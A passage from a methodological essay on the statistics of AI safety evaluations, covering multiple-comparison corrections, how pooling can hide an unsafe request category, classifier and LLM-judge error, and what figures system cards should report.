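Stricter models leave fewer answered requests for comparison, as with Llama-2-13b-chat, while very permissive models such as GPT-4.1-mini leave few refusals to study.

The difficulty probably also varies between request categories. Larsen sorted the 876 harmful prompts by keyword and classed a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 89.3% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Fifteen prompts is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, chat logs would contain many natural comparisons for copyright and almost none for self-harm. Safety training that makes refusals more consistent would leave even fewer.

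## Whether pooling prevents false alarms or hides unsafe categories

When a small category has a high measured failure rate, shrinkage lowers the estimate towards the rates in other categories. This prevents a false alarm if the high rate was due to chance, but hides an unsafe category if the model really does fail that often. The choice between direct estimates and pooling therefore depends on how often high rates are due to chance, and on how much harm false alarms and missed unsafe categories do.

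### How chance makes a category look unsafe

Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as its predecessor, and a developer compares the two in 13 categories, the number in OpenAI's October 2025 addendum. At the 5% significance level, each comparison has a 95% chance of correctly finding no change. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one finds a "significant" change is

1 − 0.95¹³ = 49%.

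About half of such reports would announce an improvement or a regression that never happened.

Chance also tends to put the smallest categories at both ends of a ranking. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% in all 13 categories, but ten have 500 cases each and three have only 20. The large categories will mostly have measured rates between 3% and 7%. A small one has a 36% chance of no failures and a 26% chance of two or more, which is a rate of at least 10%. A small category will have the lowest measured rate in 74% of reports and the highest in 60%.

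An extreme score in a small category can still be real. In the user ratings that Kawano and colleagues analysed, the categories with the least precise estimates also had the lowest satisfaction.

### Corrections for multiple comparisons

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 13 categories, a result is significant only if its p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed) is below 0.05/13, or about 0.0038. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the report to at most 5%, even if the comparisons are not independent. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and can detect more real changes. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/13, the next with 0.05/12 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

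The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged categories to 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is no more than k × 0.05/13, and flags the categories with the k smallest p-values. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.006, 0.010 and 0.030, Bonferroni and Holm each flag one category, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags three.

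All these corrections make real problems harder to detect. If a failure rate rises from 5% to 13% and each model gives 200 responses, an uncorrected test has about an 81% chance of detecting the change, compared with 47% after the Bonferroni correction. In a paired test, the two models' results must differ on at least ten prompts, all in the same direction, instead of six. If OpenAI's extremism test has 53 conversations, the smallest worsening it can detect grows from 11 percentage points to 19.

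A correction also doesn't separate important changes from trivial ones. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 on 5,000 difficult harmful prompts in each of 14 policy areas. The model scored 99.18%, 0.1 percentage points below its predecessor's 99.28%. The difference was statistically significant because the test was so large, but a review of the responses found no meaningful difference in safety.

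### Star signs and aspirin

Medical researchers have argued about subgroups for decades, and their best-known warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Within a month, 9.4% of the patients given aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of the others. Peto (2011) explains in *Current misconception 3* that the researchers then divided the patients by star sign, looked for the least promising signs and combined them. Among patients born under Libra or Gemini, 150 died with aspirin and 147 without it, so aspirin seemed useless for them, while it seemed to halve mortality among those born under Capricorn.

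Such a result is not unusual. If aspirin helps everyone equally, each sign has about a 7% chance of showing no benefit in a trial of this size, so at least one of the 12 will do so more than half the time. A test comparing Libra and Gemini with the other ten signs would give a p-value of about 0.02. But the researchers picked that pair after seeing the results, and 12 signs make 66 possible pairs, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0008.

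The same mistake has affected real patients. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, a 1978 trial suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. Only 179 of its 585 patients were women. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the treatment for men only and did not extend the approval to women until 1998.

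Peto offers three partial remedies. Researchers can name one subgroup before the trial and predict whether it will benefit more or less than the rest. They can assume that the overall proportional benefit applies roughly to everyone and give little weight to each subgroup's own result, which is close to complete pooling. They can also study a related outcome with clearer results, such as the recurrence of a cancer instead of death. Similarly, a safety team could count partly harmful responses as well as fully harmful ones.

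The first remedy is easy for AI developers, who can retest a suspicious category on new prompts. Screening 13 unchanged categories at the 5% level produces 0.65 false alarms per report on average, and retesting the flagged ones at the same level reduces that to about 0.03. Doctors can't repeat a trial as easily, so they have more reason to distrust subgroup results than AI developers have to distrust results for request categories.

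Pooling is also easy to justify for star signs, because aspirin's true effect almost certainly doesn't vary between them. Request categories differ in their policies, their training data and how easily a harmful request can pass for a harmless one, so large differences in safety are plausible. Peto warns that subgroup analyses are insensitive and often miss real differences.

### What shrinkage does to an unsafe category

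Suppose the average failure rate across categories is 2%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points, and a model fails on five of 20 requests in one category. The direct estimate for that category is 25%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 49%. The shrinkage formula, with the sampling variance calculated from those 20 requests, gives 4%. A developer whose limit is 10% would investigate the category if they used the direct estimate, but would probably ignore it if they used the shrinkage estimate.

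If the true failure rate were 2%, a sample of 20 would contain five or more failures only about once in 26,000 tests, so chance is a poor explanation for the five observed. The result is still easily significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence but, unlike shrinkage, doesn't change the estimated rate.

Much of the fall to 4% comes from calculating the sampling variance from the category's own failure rate. Up to a failure rate of 50%, more failures mean a larger variance and less weight on the category's data, so ten failures in 20 cases would give a shrunken estimate of only 5%. The method therefore lowers high failure rates sharply but leaves a rate of 0% unchanged.

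A Beta-binomial model avoids this by working with the counts directly. The table compares the two models for a category with an observed failure rate of 25%, using the same mean and spread for both.

| Failures | Shrinkage with own variance | Beta-binomial | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 4.0% | 13.3% | 8.7% to 49.1% |
| 25 of 100 | 9.5% | 21.0% | 16.9% to 34.7% |
| 250 of 1,000 | 21.0% | 24.5% | 22.3% to 27.8% |

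Every figure in the first column of estimates is below the exact interval, even with 1,000 cases. The choice of model also affects the uncertainty. After five failures in 20, the probability that the true rate exceeds 10% is about 2% under the usual method and about 70% under the Beta-binomial model.

### A real outlier

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners for cyberdefence. On single harmful requests, the model gave a harmless response 97.84% of the time, compared with 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6. This 1.4-point drop means that the failure rate roughly tripled, from 0.7% to 2.2%.

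Anthropic traced the fall almost entirely to the category of illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed to respond appropriately more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. The figures are consistent with that explanation. If this was one of 16 equally weighted categories, a 23-point rise in its failure rate would raise the overall failure rate by 1.4 points.

The system card gives no sample size or interval for the category. If the overall margin of ±0.12 points is a 95% interval for independent responses, it implies about 56,000 responses, or 3,500 per category if Anthropic divided them evenly. Many were probably answers to the same prompts in seven languages and with two settings. But even 250 independent prompts would give an interval of only about five points either side of 25%, so chance can't explain the gap between the two models.

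With the mean and spread used above, ordinary shrinkage would have given an estimate of 24% if the category's 3,500 responses were independent, 15% if they were equivalent to only 250 independent responses, and 4% if Anthropic had tested 20. Pooling would have done little harm with 3,500 independent responses but would have hidden the problem with 20.

Anthropic found the problem because it had just added the category. The Opus 4.6 system card, which covered 15 topics but not this one, had reported a harmless rate of 99.64%. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on a harder set of prompts that still lacked the category, the two models scored almost the same, 99.14% and 99.19%. An estimate of the harmful rate for substances based on those results would have been about 1%. Kawano and colleagues suggest extending their smoother to categories with no labels at all, but such an estimate would be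 badly wrong in a case like this.

The weakness reappeared in September 2026. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation), Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic again attributed most of the gap to illegal substances, and said it had seen the pattern in earlier releases. It also said its grading is deliberately strict. In one response graded as a failure, the model refused to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, the model's overall score rose to 99.53%.

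### Why a low average error is not enough

Studies of shrinkage usually measure success by the average error over all categories, and a method can do well on that measure without identifying the worst category. Suppose 15 categories have a true failure rate of 2% and one has a rate of 10%, with 20 cases in each. Direct estimates have a typical error of 3.5 points. Reporting the overall average for every category reduces the typical error to 2.1 points and cuts the mean squared error by more than 60%, but readers can no longer tell which category is unsafe.

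Average coverage has the same limitation. The benchmark study by Kawano and colleagues found good coverage when averaged over question types. That result could occur if the interval for every type misses occasionally, or if the interval for one unusual type misses in every sample.

Shrinkage can also change which category looks worst when sample sizes differ. In the example above, a category with 50 failures in 1,000 has a shrunken estimate of 4.8%, which is higher than the estimate for the category with five failures in 20. If all categories have the same sampling variance and the same prediction, shrinkage moves their estimates closer together but keeps their order.

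### What better models can repair

A good predictor gives each category its own target. Opus 4.6's failure rate on substances, just under 5%, would have been a natural predictor for Mythos Preview. Moving the target from 2% to 5% raises the estimate for five failures in 20 from 4% to about 7%. That is an improvement, but an earlier model's failure rate can't predict a failure that first appears in the newer model.

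Grouping categories into families helps if related categories fail together. Drug use might reasonably belong with disordered eating and self-harm, since all three involve people who may harm themselves. But Mythos Preview failed on only 1.8% of disordered eating requests and 0.4% of suicide and self-harm requests, so shrinking the drug use estimate towards their average of 1.1% would have lowered it to about 3%. In September, disordered eating did contribute to the fall in the score, so the same family would have been more informative then.

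Li (2025), in *Learning Across Experiments and Time*, tested a method that pools each online experiment only with others that had similar traffic and similar estimated results. The method chooses this group using predictions that exclude the experiment's own result, to avoid using the same noise twice. On 78 experiments at the fashion retailer ASOS, this method reduced the mean squared error by 27.2%, compared with 1.2% for pooling all the experiments towards one average.

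These results support selective pooling, but local pooling failed to improve the estimates for about 18% of the experiments. A category unlike all the others has no suitable neighbours to pool with.

Heavier-tailed models handle outliers more directly. The standard model's normal distribution makes extreme categories almost impossible. With a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of three percentage points, a true rate of 25% is 7.7 standard deviations above the mean. An analyst can instead assume that 95% of categories follow the Beta distribution used in the table and that the other 5% could have any failure rate from 0% to 100%. This raises the estimate for a category with five failures in 20 from 13% to 19%. With one failure in 20, the estimate rises only from 3.5% to 3.6%, so the model still dampens small fluctuations.

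The 5% share of outliers is a guess, however. If only 1% of categories are outliers, the estimate for five failures is 15%. A dozen categories are too few to tell these assumptions apart, so the analyst would need results from many earlier models or would have to show how the estimate changes with the assumed share.

### A test with known outliers

To compare the methods roughly, suppose one category has a true failure rate of 25% and 15 others have a rate of 2%, with 20 cases in each. The developer investigates any category with a reported rate above 10%.

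| Method | Failures needed for an alarm | Chance of catching the unsafe category | Chance of any false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 3 | 91% | 10% |
| Beta-binomial | 4 | 77% | 0.9% |
| Shrinkage with own variance | 17 | almost none | almost none |

When sample sizes are equal, the Beta-binomial model raises the alarm threshold from three failures to four, which an analyst could also do without pooling. The most common pooling formula hides unsafe categories here, although pooling does not have to. If a false alarm only means running a few hundred more prompts, the direct estimate is better for screening. The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the mean and the spread, which would be uncertain in practice.

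A proper test would use data in which every outcome is known, as in both datasets that Kawano and colleagues analysed. Researchers could change enough outcomes in one category to make it unsafe, draw hundreds of small samples and record how often each method flags that category. They would also need to record false alarms in the other categories and check interval coverage for the altered category separately. For a fair comparison, they should set the alarm thresholds so that every method has the same false alarm rate.

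The results would probably depend on the kind of outlier, so the researchers should vary its size, how well the predictors anticipate it, and whether related categories also fail. Changing labels is artificial because an automated judge would still score the original responses. Training a small model to comply with harmful requests in just one category would be more realistic.

Anthropic may already have the best data for testing this. It could repeatedly draw 20 prompts per category from its full Mythos Preview results, apply each method to each draw, and count how often the illegal substances category stands out.

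## Whether labelling errors matter more than small counts

Under any approach, a person or an automated system must first sort the cases into categories and grade the responses. A classifier can label 99.9% of all messages correctly, yet most of the messages it puts in a rare category may not belong there.

### A category made mostly of false positives

Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose also that a classifier flags 90% of those messages (its sensitivity) and leaves 99.9% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

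| | True cases | Other messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |

Only 8% of the flagged messages are real cases, and the category appears to make up 0.109% of traffic, eleven times its true share. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.05% would reduce the flagged messages to about 590 and the apparent share by 46%, even with no change in the users.

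OpenAI also noted, in a footnote to its October 2025 post, that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It tolerates some false positives because a stricter system would miss too many unsafe conversations. Its published share of 0.01% of messages can't be the raw output of a classifier like the one above, which would flag 0.1% of messages even if no user had symptoms. OpenAI must have used a more specific classifier or corrected the count, but it published neither error rate.

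The problem also affects categories much less rare than this one. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) is a study of language-model judges that look for hidden manipulative intentions. It reports that precision, the share of flagged cases that really contain such intentions, collapses when only 5% of all cases do.

### How false positives distort the failure rate

Suppose the model fails on 20% of the real cases, but on only 1% of the harmless messages that the classifier flags by mistake. The failure rate among flagged messages is then

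(90 × 0.20 + 1,000 × 0.01) / 1,090 = 2.6%,

about an eighth of the true rate. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 3.5%. With 100 times as much traffic it would run from 2.5% to 2.7%, so more data would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Pooling would not correct it either, because 2.6% would look unremarkable beside the other categories.

Comparisons over time also go wrong.

| Situation | Measured failure rate |
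|---|---|
| Original model and classifier | 2.6% |
| New model fails half as often on real cases | 1.7% |
| Same model, classifier with half the false positives | 3.9% |

A 50% improvement in the model looks like a 32% improvement, and a better classifier makes an unchanged model look about 50% worse. OpenAI expects to keep refining its definitions and warns that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. Running the new classifier on the old model's conversations would make the results comparable again.

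Errors in grading responses have the same effect, even if every case is in the right category. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared a GPT-4o judge with clinicians. In 1,350 pairs of ratings, the judge understated a serious risk 61 times and overstated a lesser one 53 times. These errors almost cancelled out in a sample where the judge rated about 22% of responses as potentially very harmful. The figures imply that it missed roughly a fifth of the serious cases and raised a false alarm on 5% of the rest. If only 1% of responses were seriously harmful, the same error rates would produce an apparent rate of about 5.8%.

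### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can work backwards to the true share. If θ is the true share, p the apparent share, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, then

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the estimator that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language-model judges:

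θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1)/0.899, or one in 10,000, which is correct only because we assumed that we knew the specificity exactly. The next table keeps the apparent share at 0.109% and changes only the assumed specificity.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 6.6 in 10,000 |
| 99.90% | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| 99.89% | −0.1 in 10,000 |

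An error of a hundredth of a percentage point is enough to make the category disappear.

In practice, the analyst estimates specificity from messages that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of messages the classifier has read, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled negatives and positives. Reading more messages reduces only the p(1 − p)/n term. With 10,000 labelled negatives, uncertainty about the specificity alone produces a standard error of 3.5 in 10,000, three and a half times the true share.

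Epidemiologists had this problem in 2020, when a survey in Santa Clara County, California, found coronavirus antibodies in 1.5% of its participants. The test had given two false positives on samples known to be negative, a rate of 0.5%, which implies about 400 samples. The exact 95% interval for that rate would then be 0.06% to 1.8%, so every positive result in the survey could have been false. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) concluded that the data alone did not rule out a prevalence of zero, although common sense did. When *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) allowed for the uncertain error rates, the distribution of plausible prevalences had a second peak at zero. In *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020), Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, including the survey's lead author, warn that ordinary large-sample and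 bootstrap intervals can be unreliable in this situation.

AI evaluators have run into the same difficulty. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether AI systems recommend items that are in a catalogue. For one film dataset, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected for the judge's errors were below zero.

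### Using the classifier to choose what people read

Correcting a classifier's count can take more human work than ignoring the classifier. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derived the number of human labels that a simple random sample needs, divided by the number needed to correct a judge to the same precision:

θ(1 − θ)(q₀ + q₁ − 1)² / [θ√(q₁(1 − q₁)) + (1 − θ)√(q₀(1 − q₀))]².

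The judge saves labels only if this ratio is above 1. In the psychosis example it is 0.08, so the correction would need about 12 times as many labels as a random sample, even with unlimited judging.

Using a model as a judge often doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed for common outcomes either. Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark, and the judge saved labels in only six of the 56 pairings. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as grading a random sample by hand.

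The same classifier is much more useful for finding cases than for counting them. Of the messages it flags, 8% are real cases, compared with one in 10,000 of all messages. If people read all 1,090 flagged messages, they would find the 90 real cases, including 18 failures. That is a failure rate of 20%, with a Wilson interval from 13% to 29%. Once people have removed the false positives, the small count is again the main source of uncertainty.

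The classifier also missed ten real cases. Depending on how many of them the model handled badly, the failure rate among all 100 would be between 18% and 28%. This range is fairly narrow, but it depends on knowing that ten cases were missed, which is hard to learn by sampling. A random sample of 5,000 unflagged messages would have only a 5% chance of containing one of them.

In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), people checked 4,800 conversations that a model had labelled non-toxic and found four toxic ones. The study calls the resulting 0.083% a false-negative rate, but it is the share of "non-toxic" labels that were wrong, not the share of toxic conversations that the model missed. Its interval runs from 0.023% to 0.213%, or about 28 to 260 missed cases among the roughly 120,000 conversations that the sample represents. Confirmed cases were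 also scarce in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026). Its researchers oversampled flagged transcripts but still had difficulty reaching their target of 100 verified violations, so their estimates of the scanner's sensitivity had wide intervals.

A two-stage search can work well when the rare cases are easy to recognise. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, searched 5,018,079 Texas police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. A text-pattern search flagged 6,840, and a language model confirmed 5,333 of those. They also ran the model on about 500,000 of the remaining reports to estimate how many cases the search had missed, and people checked a sample of its classifications. They estimated 5,467 such crashes, or about one in 900, with an interval from 5,306 to 5,577.

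The interval is narrow because Rafe and Das corrected the model's errors only among the flagged reports. Most of those were real cases, so a small false-positive rate has little effect there. A veiled reference to suicide is much harder to find than the word "pregnant", so a safety team should expect to miss more. Rafe and Das also estimate that the reports mention at most about 3% of the pregnant drivers expected in crashes. Similarly, even a perfect classifier of chat messages would find only the distress that users express.

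### When clinicians disagree

Human labels are less reliable than these calculations assume. Clinicians who reviewed responses for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable or undesirable.

That figure helps show how often GPT-4o failed in the review, which OpenAI did not say. If GPT-4o had failed in only 10% of its responses and the new model in 6.1%, the average would have been about 8%. Two clinicians who each reject 8% of responses can disagree on at most 16% of them, so they must agree on at least 84%. The reported agreement is lower, so GPT-4o must have failed in more than 10% of its responses, provided that the agreement figure covers the same responses.

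If the disagreements were random mistakes, they would make the new model's improvement look too small. Two clinicians who each misjudge 15% of responses, in either direction, would agree about 75% of the time. OpenAI reported a 39% reduction in failures for mental health, which is equivalent to a fall from 50% to 30.5%. With that error rate, a measured fall of this size would correspond to a true fall from 50% to 22%, a 56% reduction.

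Disagreements between expert raters may not be random. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses on eight factors. Reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention-deficit disorder. Some were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different clinical philosophies, such as putting safety first or keeping the user engaged.

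Three raters are too few to show how much clinicians differ in general, and rating on a scale is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict. But the results suggest that a failure rate for self-harm depends partly on which clinicians the developer asks, and collecting more labels from the same ones would not change that.

### When judges disagree

Percentage agreement also says little about a rare label. If 1% of responses are failures, a judge that never reports a failure agrees with a perfect grader 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

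kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a mental health safety judge agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Kireyev's study of refusals shows that two judges can agree on most responses and still disagree on most of those with the rare label. The study's main judge and WildGuard, an open safety classifier, agreed on 89% of responses overall. But for GPT-4o-mini in general traffic, WildGuard labelled as answers 82% of the responses that the main judge had labelled as refusals, probably because this model often declines softly while offering something else. The study's counts imply that the judges still agreed on about 87% of responses in that group, since both labelled most of them as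 answers. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.2.

When Kireyev repeated the analysis with WildGuard's labels, six of the seven significant reductions in re-engagement remained significant: those for the three GPT-4 releases, Vicuna-33b and both GPT-4o groups. The estimates for the GPT-4 releases shrank by 12% to 31%. The seventh estimate, for Vicuna-13b, went from −7.1 points to −1.8 and was no longer significant. The estimate for Llama-13b went from +0.3 points to −2.4 and became significant. The estimate for GPT-4o-mini in general traffic changed sign but was not significant with either set of labels. The WildGuard intervals do not account for repeated users, so even the results that remained significant are less certain than they appear.

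### Errors that depend on the outcome

If a judge confuses refusals with answers at random, the refused and answered groups become more alike and the estimated effect moves towards zero. Errors related to the outcome can exaggerate the effect or reverse it. For example, if the judge labels some useful answers as soft refusals, and those users left because they were satisfied, their departures would count against refusals.

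Kireyev calculated how common such errors would have to be. If m₁ is the re-engagement rate after labelled refusals and m₀ is the predicted rate without a refusal, the effect disappears when a share

1 − m₁/m₀

of the labelled refusals were really answers and none of those users wrote again. For the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo, this share is 49%, whereas WildGuard disputed only 6.4% of the refusals. Across the seven significant groups, the threshold was between 2.1 and 7.6 times the share in dispute.

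These margins are somewhat optimistic. When Kireyev flipped labels and reran the whole analysis for the January 2024 GPT-4-Turbo, the effect disappeared at 17.6% rather than the calculated 31.5%. Two judges can also make the same mistake, so the error rate can be higher than their rate of disagreement.

In safety testing, this kind of error can arise when a classifier uses the model's response as well as the user's messages. Suppose 20 of 100 self-harm conversations contain a failure. Safe responses usually mention a helpline, so the classifier correctly labels 95% of the conversations with safe responses as self-harm, but only 60% of those with failures. The resulting sample has 76 safe responses and 12 failures, which gives an estimated failure rate of 14% when the true rate is 20%. Classifying the user's messages alone would largely prevent this in short conversations.

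### Errors that differ between models

A judge's error rates can also differ between treated and control data. Suppose an old model and a new one both fail 5% of the time, and a judge catches 80% of failures from either. If it wrongly flags 3% of the old model's safe responses but only 1% of the new model's, the measured failure rates are 6.9% and 5.0%. The new model appears to have cut failures by 28%.

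Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case when comparing two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but one judge graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
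| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models' results with the same judge error rates was worse than not correcting them. Using separate labels for each model gave the right direction for the difference, but the interval still excluded the true value. On mathematics questions, the judge's error rates for the two models were not significantly different, yet the shared correction produced a significant gap of 8.9 points when the true gap was 0.3. A developer therefore can't safely reuse error rates measured on an earlier model to correct the results for a new one.

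### How many human labels it takes

A judge's scores still need correcting even when they agree well with people's. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) demonstrates this with 860 student essays on four topics. The average score from six judges agreed substantially with human raters (kappa 0.66), and a test on the judges' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). A prediction-powered correction with 30 random human labels per topic also found none (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of essays to label, the corrected test gave a false alarm 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

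Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels for each condition and sets 15 as the minimum. The squared correlation between judge and human labels should be at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth about 1.5 labels without the judge. Below 0.2, the judge is not worth using. The psychosis classifier has a squared correlation of 0.07, despite its specificity of 99.9%.

Thirty labels are enough for essay scores but not for rare failures. If a model fails 2% of the time, a random sample of 30 responses has a 55% chance of containing no failures, and a judge that never reports a failure would agree perfectly with the human labels. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements to the labels when this happens, one in each direction. With the untuned correction, this would widen the interval from zero to about nine points either side, which reflects the uncertainty better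 but is far too wide to measure a 2% failure rate. An evaluator could instead have people label mostly the responses that the judge flags, and weight the results. Arawjo's software does not yet support that design.

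## What a report should state and when it should withhold a figure

A score of "98% safe" could come from 5,000 random conversations graded by people, or from 50 hard prompts graded by a judge that misses most failures. Readers can tell which only if the developer publishes more than the score. The table lists ten items to report for each request category and the error each one exposes.

| What to state | Error it exposes |
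|---|---|
| The estimand: which requests, which model version, which safeguards, what counts as a failure | Applying a hard test's score to everyday use, or crediting the model with a filter's work |
| How the developer chose and weighted the prompts | A test built from the old model's failures, or a sample in which rare cases count too much |
| Cases and failures for each model | A percentage based on a handful of cases, or a comparison with almost no data on one side |
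| An interval and its method | A chance difference that looks like a change, or a zero-width interval after a clean test |
| Distinct prompts and users, and repeats of each | Copies of one case counted as separate evidence |
| The judge's measured error in this category, for each model | False alarms counted as failures, or a judge that favours one model's style |
| For comparisons from logs, treated and control counts, overlap, and effective sample size on each side | A comparison between different kinds of request |
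| Any pooled estimate, beside the direct one | An unsafe category hidden by its neighbours, or a forecast mistaken for a measurement |
| How many categories and comparisons the developer examined | A lucky result picked from many |
| Rules for excluding or merging categories, and when the developer fixed them | Dropping a category because its result was bad |

Most of these items take no extra work to report, because the developer already needs them to calculate the score. The main exception is the judge's error, which takes human labels to measure. The most useful items are the numbers of cases and failures for each model. With them, anyone can calculate an approximate interval, combine the result with another test's, or see that one side of a comparison has very few cases.

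The estimand has to specify the instructions given to the model, because they can reverse a comparison between models. In its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) reports how often its models acknowledge other points of view on political questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so less often than Claude Sonnet 5 without a system prompt (41.4% against 45.7%), but more often with the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app (60.2% against 52.9%).

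A report should define "safeguards", because companies seem to use the word differently. OpenAI runs its category tests without "system-level safeguards", meaning protections outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that its tests include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise, but it contrasts this setup with a version of the model trained only to be helpful. Anthropic's use of the word therefore seems to include safety training as well, so the two companies' statements differ less than they sound.

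### Official guidance

NIST, the US standards institute, has drafted guidance (NIST AI 800-2) on automated benchmark tests. According to Samadi's *Reading Tables in AI Safety Reports* (2026), the draft calls for evaluation practices that support validity, transparency and reproducibility. A valid test measures what the later claim depends on. Transparency means readers can see enough of the procedure to understand the result, and reproducibility means someone else could check or repeat it. NIST's paper on statistical models is more specific about the difference between a benchmark's own questions and the wider population of similar questions.

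Developers can still decide what to print under these principles. The first six items in the table are one way to apply the principles to a single category, and the last four deal with problems that arise when there are many categories or no controlled test.

Samadi reads a safety table by asking seven questions. Most match items above, such as what the developer tested, against which comparator and with which protections. Two go beyond the statistics and concern at what threshold the result has consequences and what sentence the developer writes after presenting the numbers. The latter is a good test of current practice, since developers often follow a table of small samples by saying that the new model is "comparable" to the old one.

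### What current system cards print

The next table covers OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), Anthropic's October summary for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

| Results | What the developer prints | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, category scores | Scores for seven models in eight categories, and how OpenAI chose the prompts | Counts, intervals, repeats, judge's error |
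| GPT-5.5 Instant, category scores | The same for four models, with an asterisk for significant changes | Counts, intervals, repeats, judge's error |
| GPT-5.6, simulated deployment | Rates per 100,000 responses, and the significance test | Number of conversations, judge's error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Percentages, with the number of requests for most tests | The size of the "margin of error", judge's error |
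| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Change from an earlier model | The failure rate itself, counts, intervals |

OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models performed similarly to earlier ones except on gore. The seven gore scores all match whole numbers of successes out of 65, so the test probably has 65 prompts. On that assumption, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19 and GPT-5.5 failed 13. This difference is significant at the 5% level only if Sol failed the same 13 prompts as GPT-5.5 plus six others. If Sol passed one of those 13 and failed seven others, the p-value is 7%. Luna, the smallest of the three new models, failed 27, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Readers can infer these counts only because the scores are given to three decimal places.

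The asterisks in the GPT-5.5 Instant card mark differences that are significant under the exact paired test, which uses only the prompts on which two models differ. A fall of 5.1 points in sexual content has an asterisk, but falls of 5.7 points in extremism and 7.7 points in hate do not. The most likely reason is that the sexual content test has more prompts. OpenAI calls the new model "comparable" to its predecessor in the categories without an asterisk, and defines "comparable" as not significantly different.

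For extremism, the score fell from 100% to 94.3%. If that test has 53 prompts, as the scores suggest, the new model failed three and the old one failed none. The p-value is 25%, so OpenAI was right to leave out the asterisk. But the 95% interval for the new model's failure rate runs from about 2% to 15%, and readers who see "comparable" are unlikely to realize the rate could be that high.

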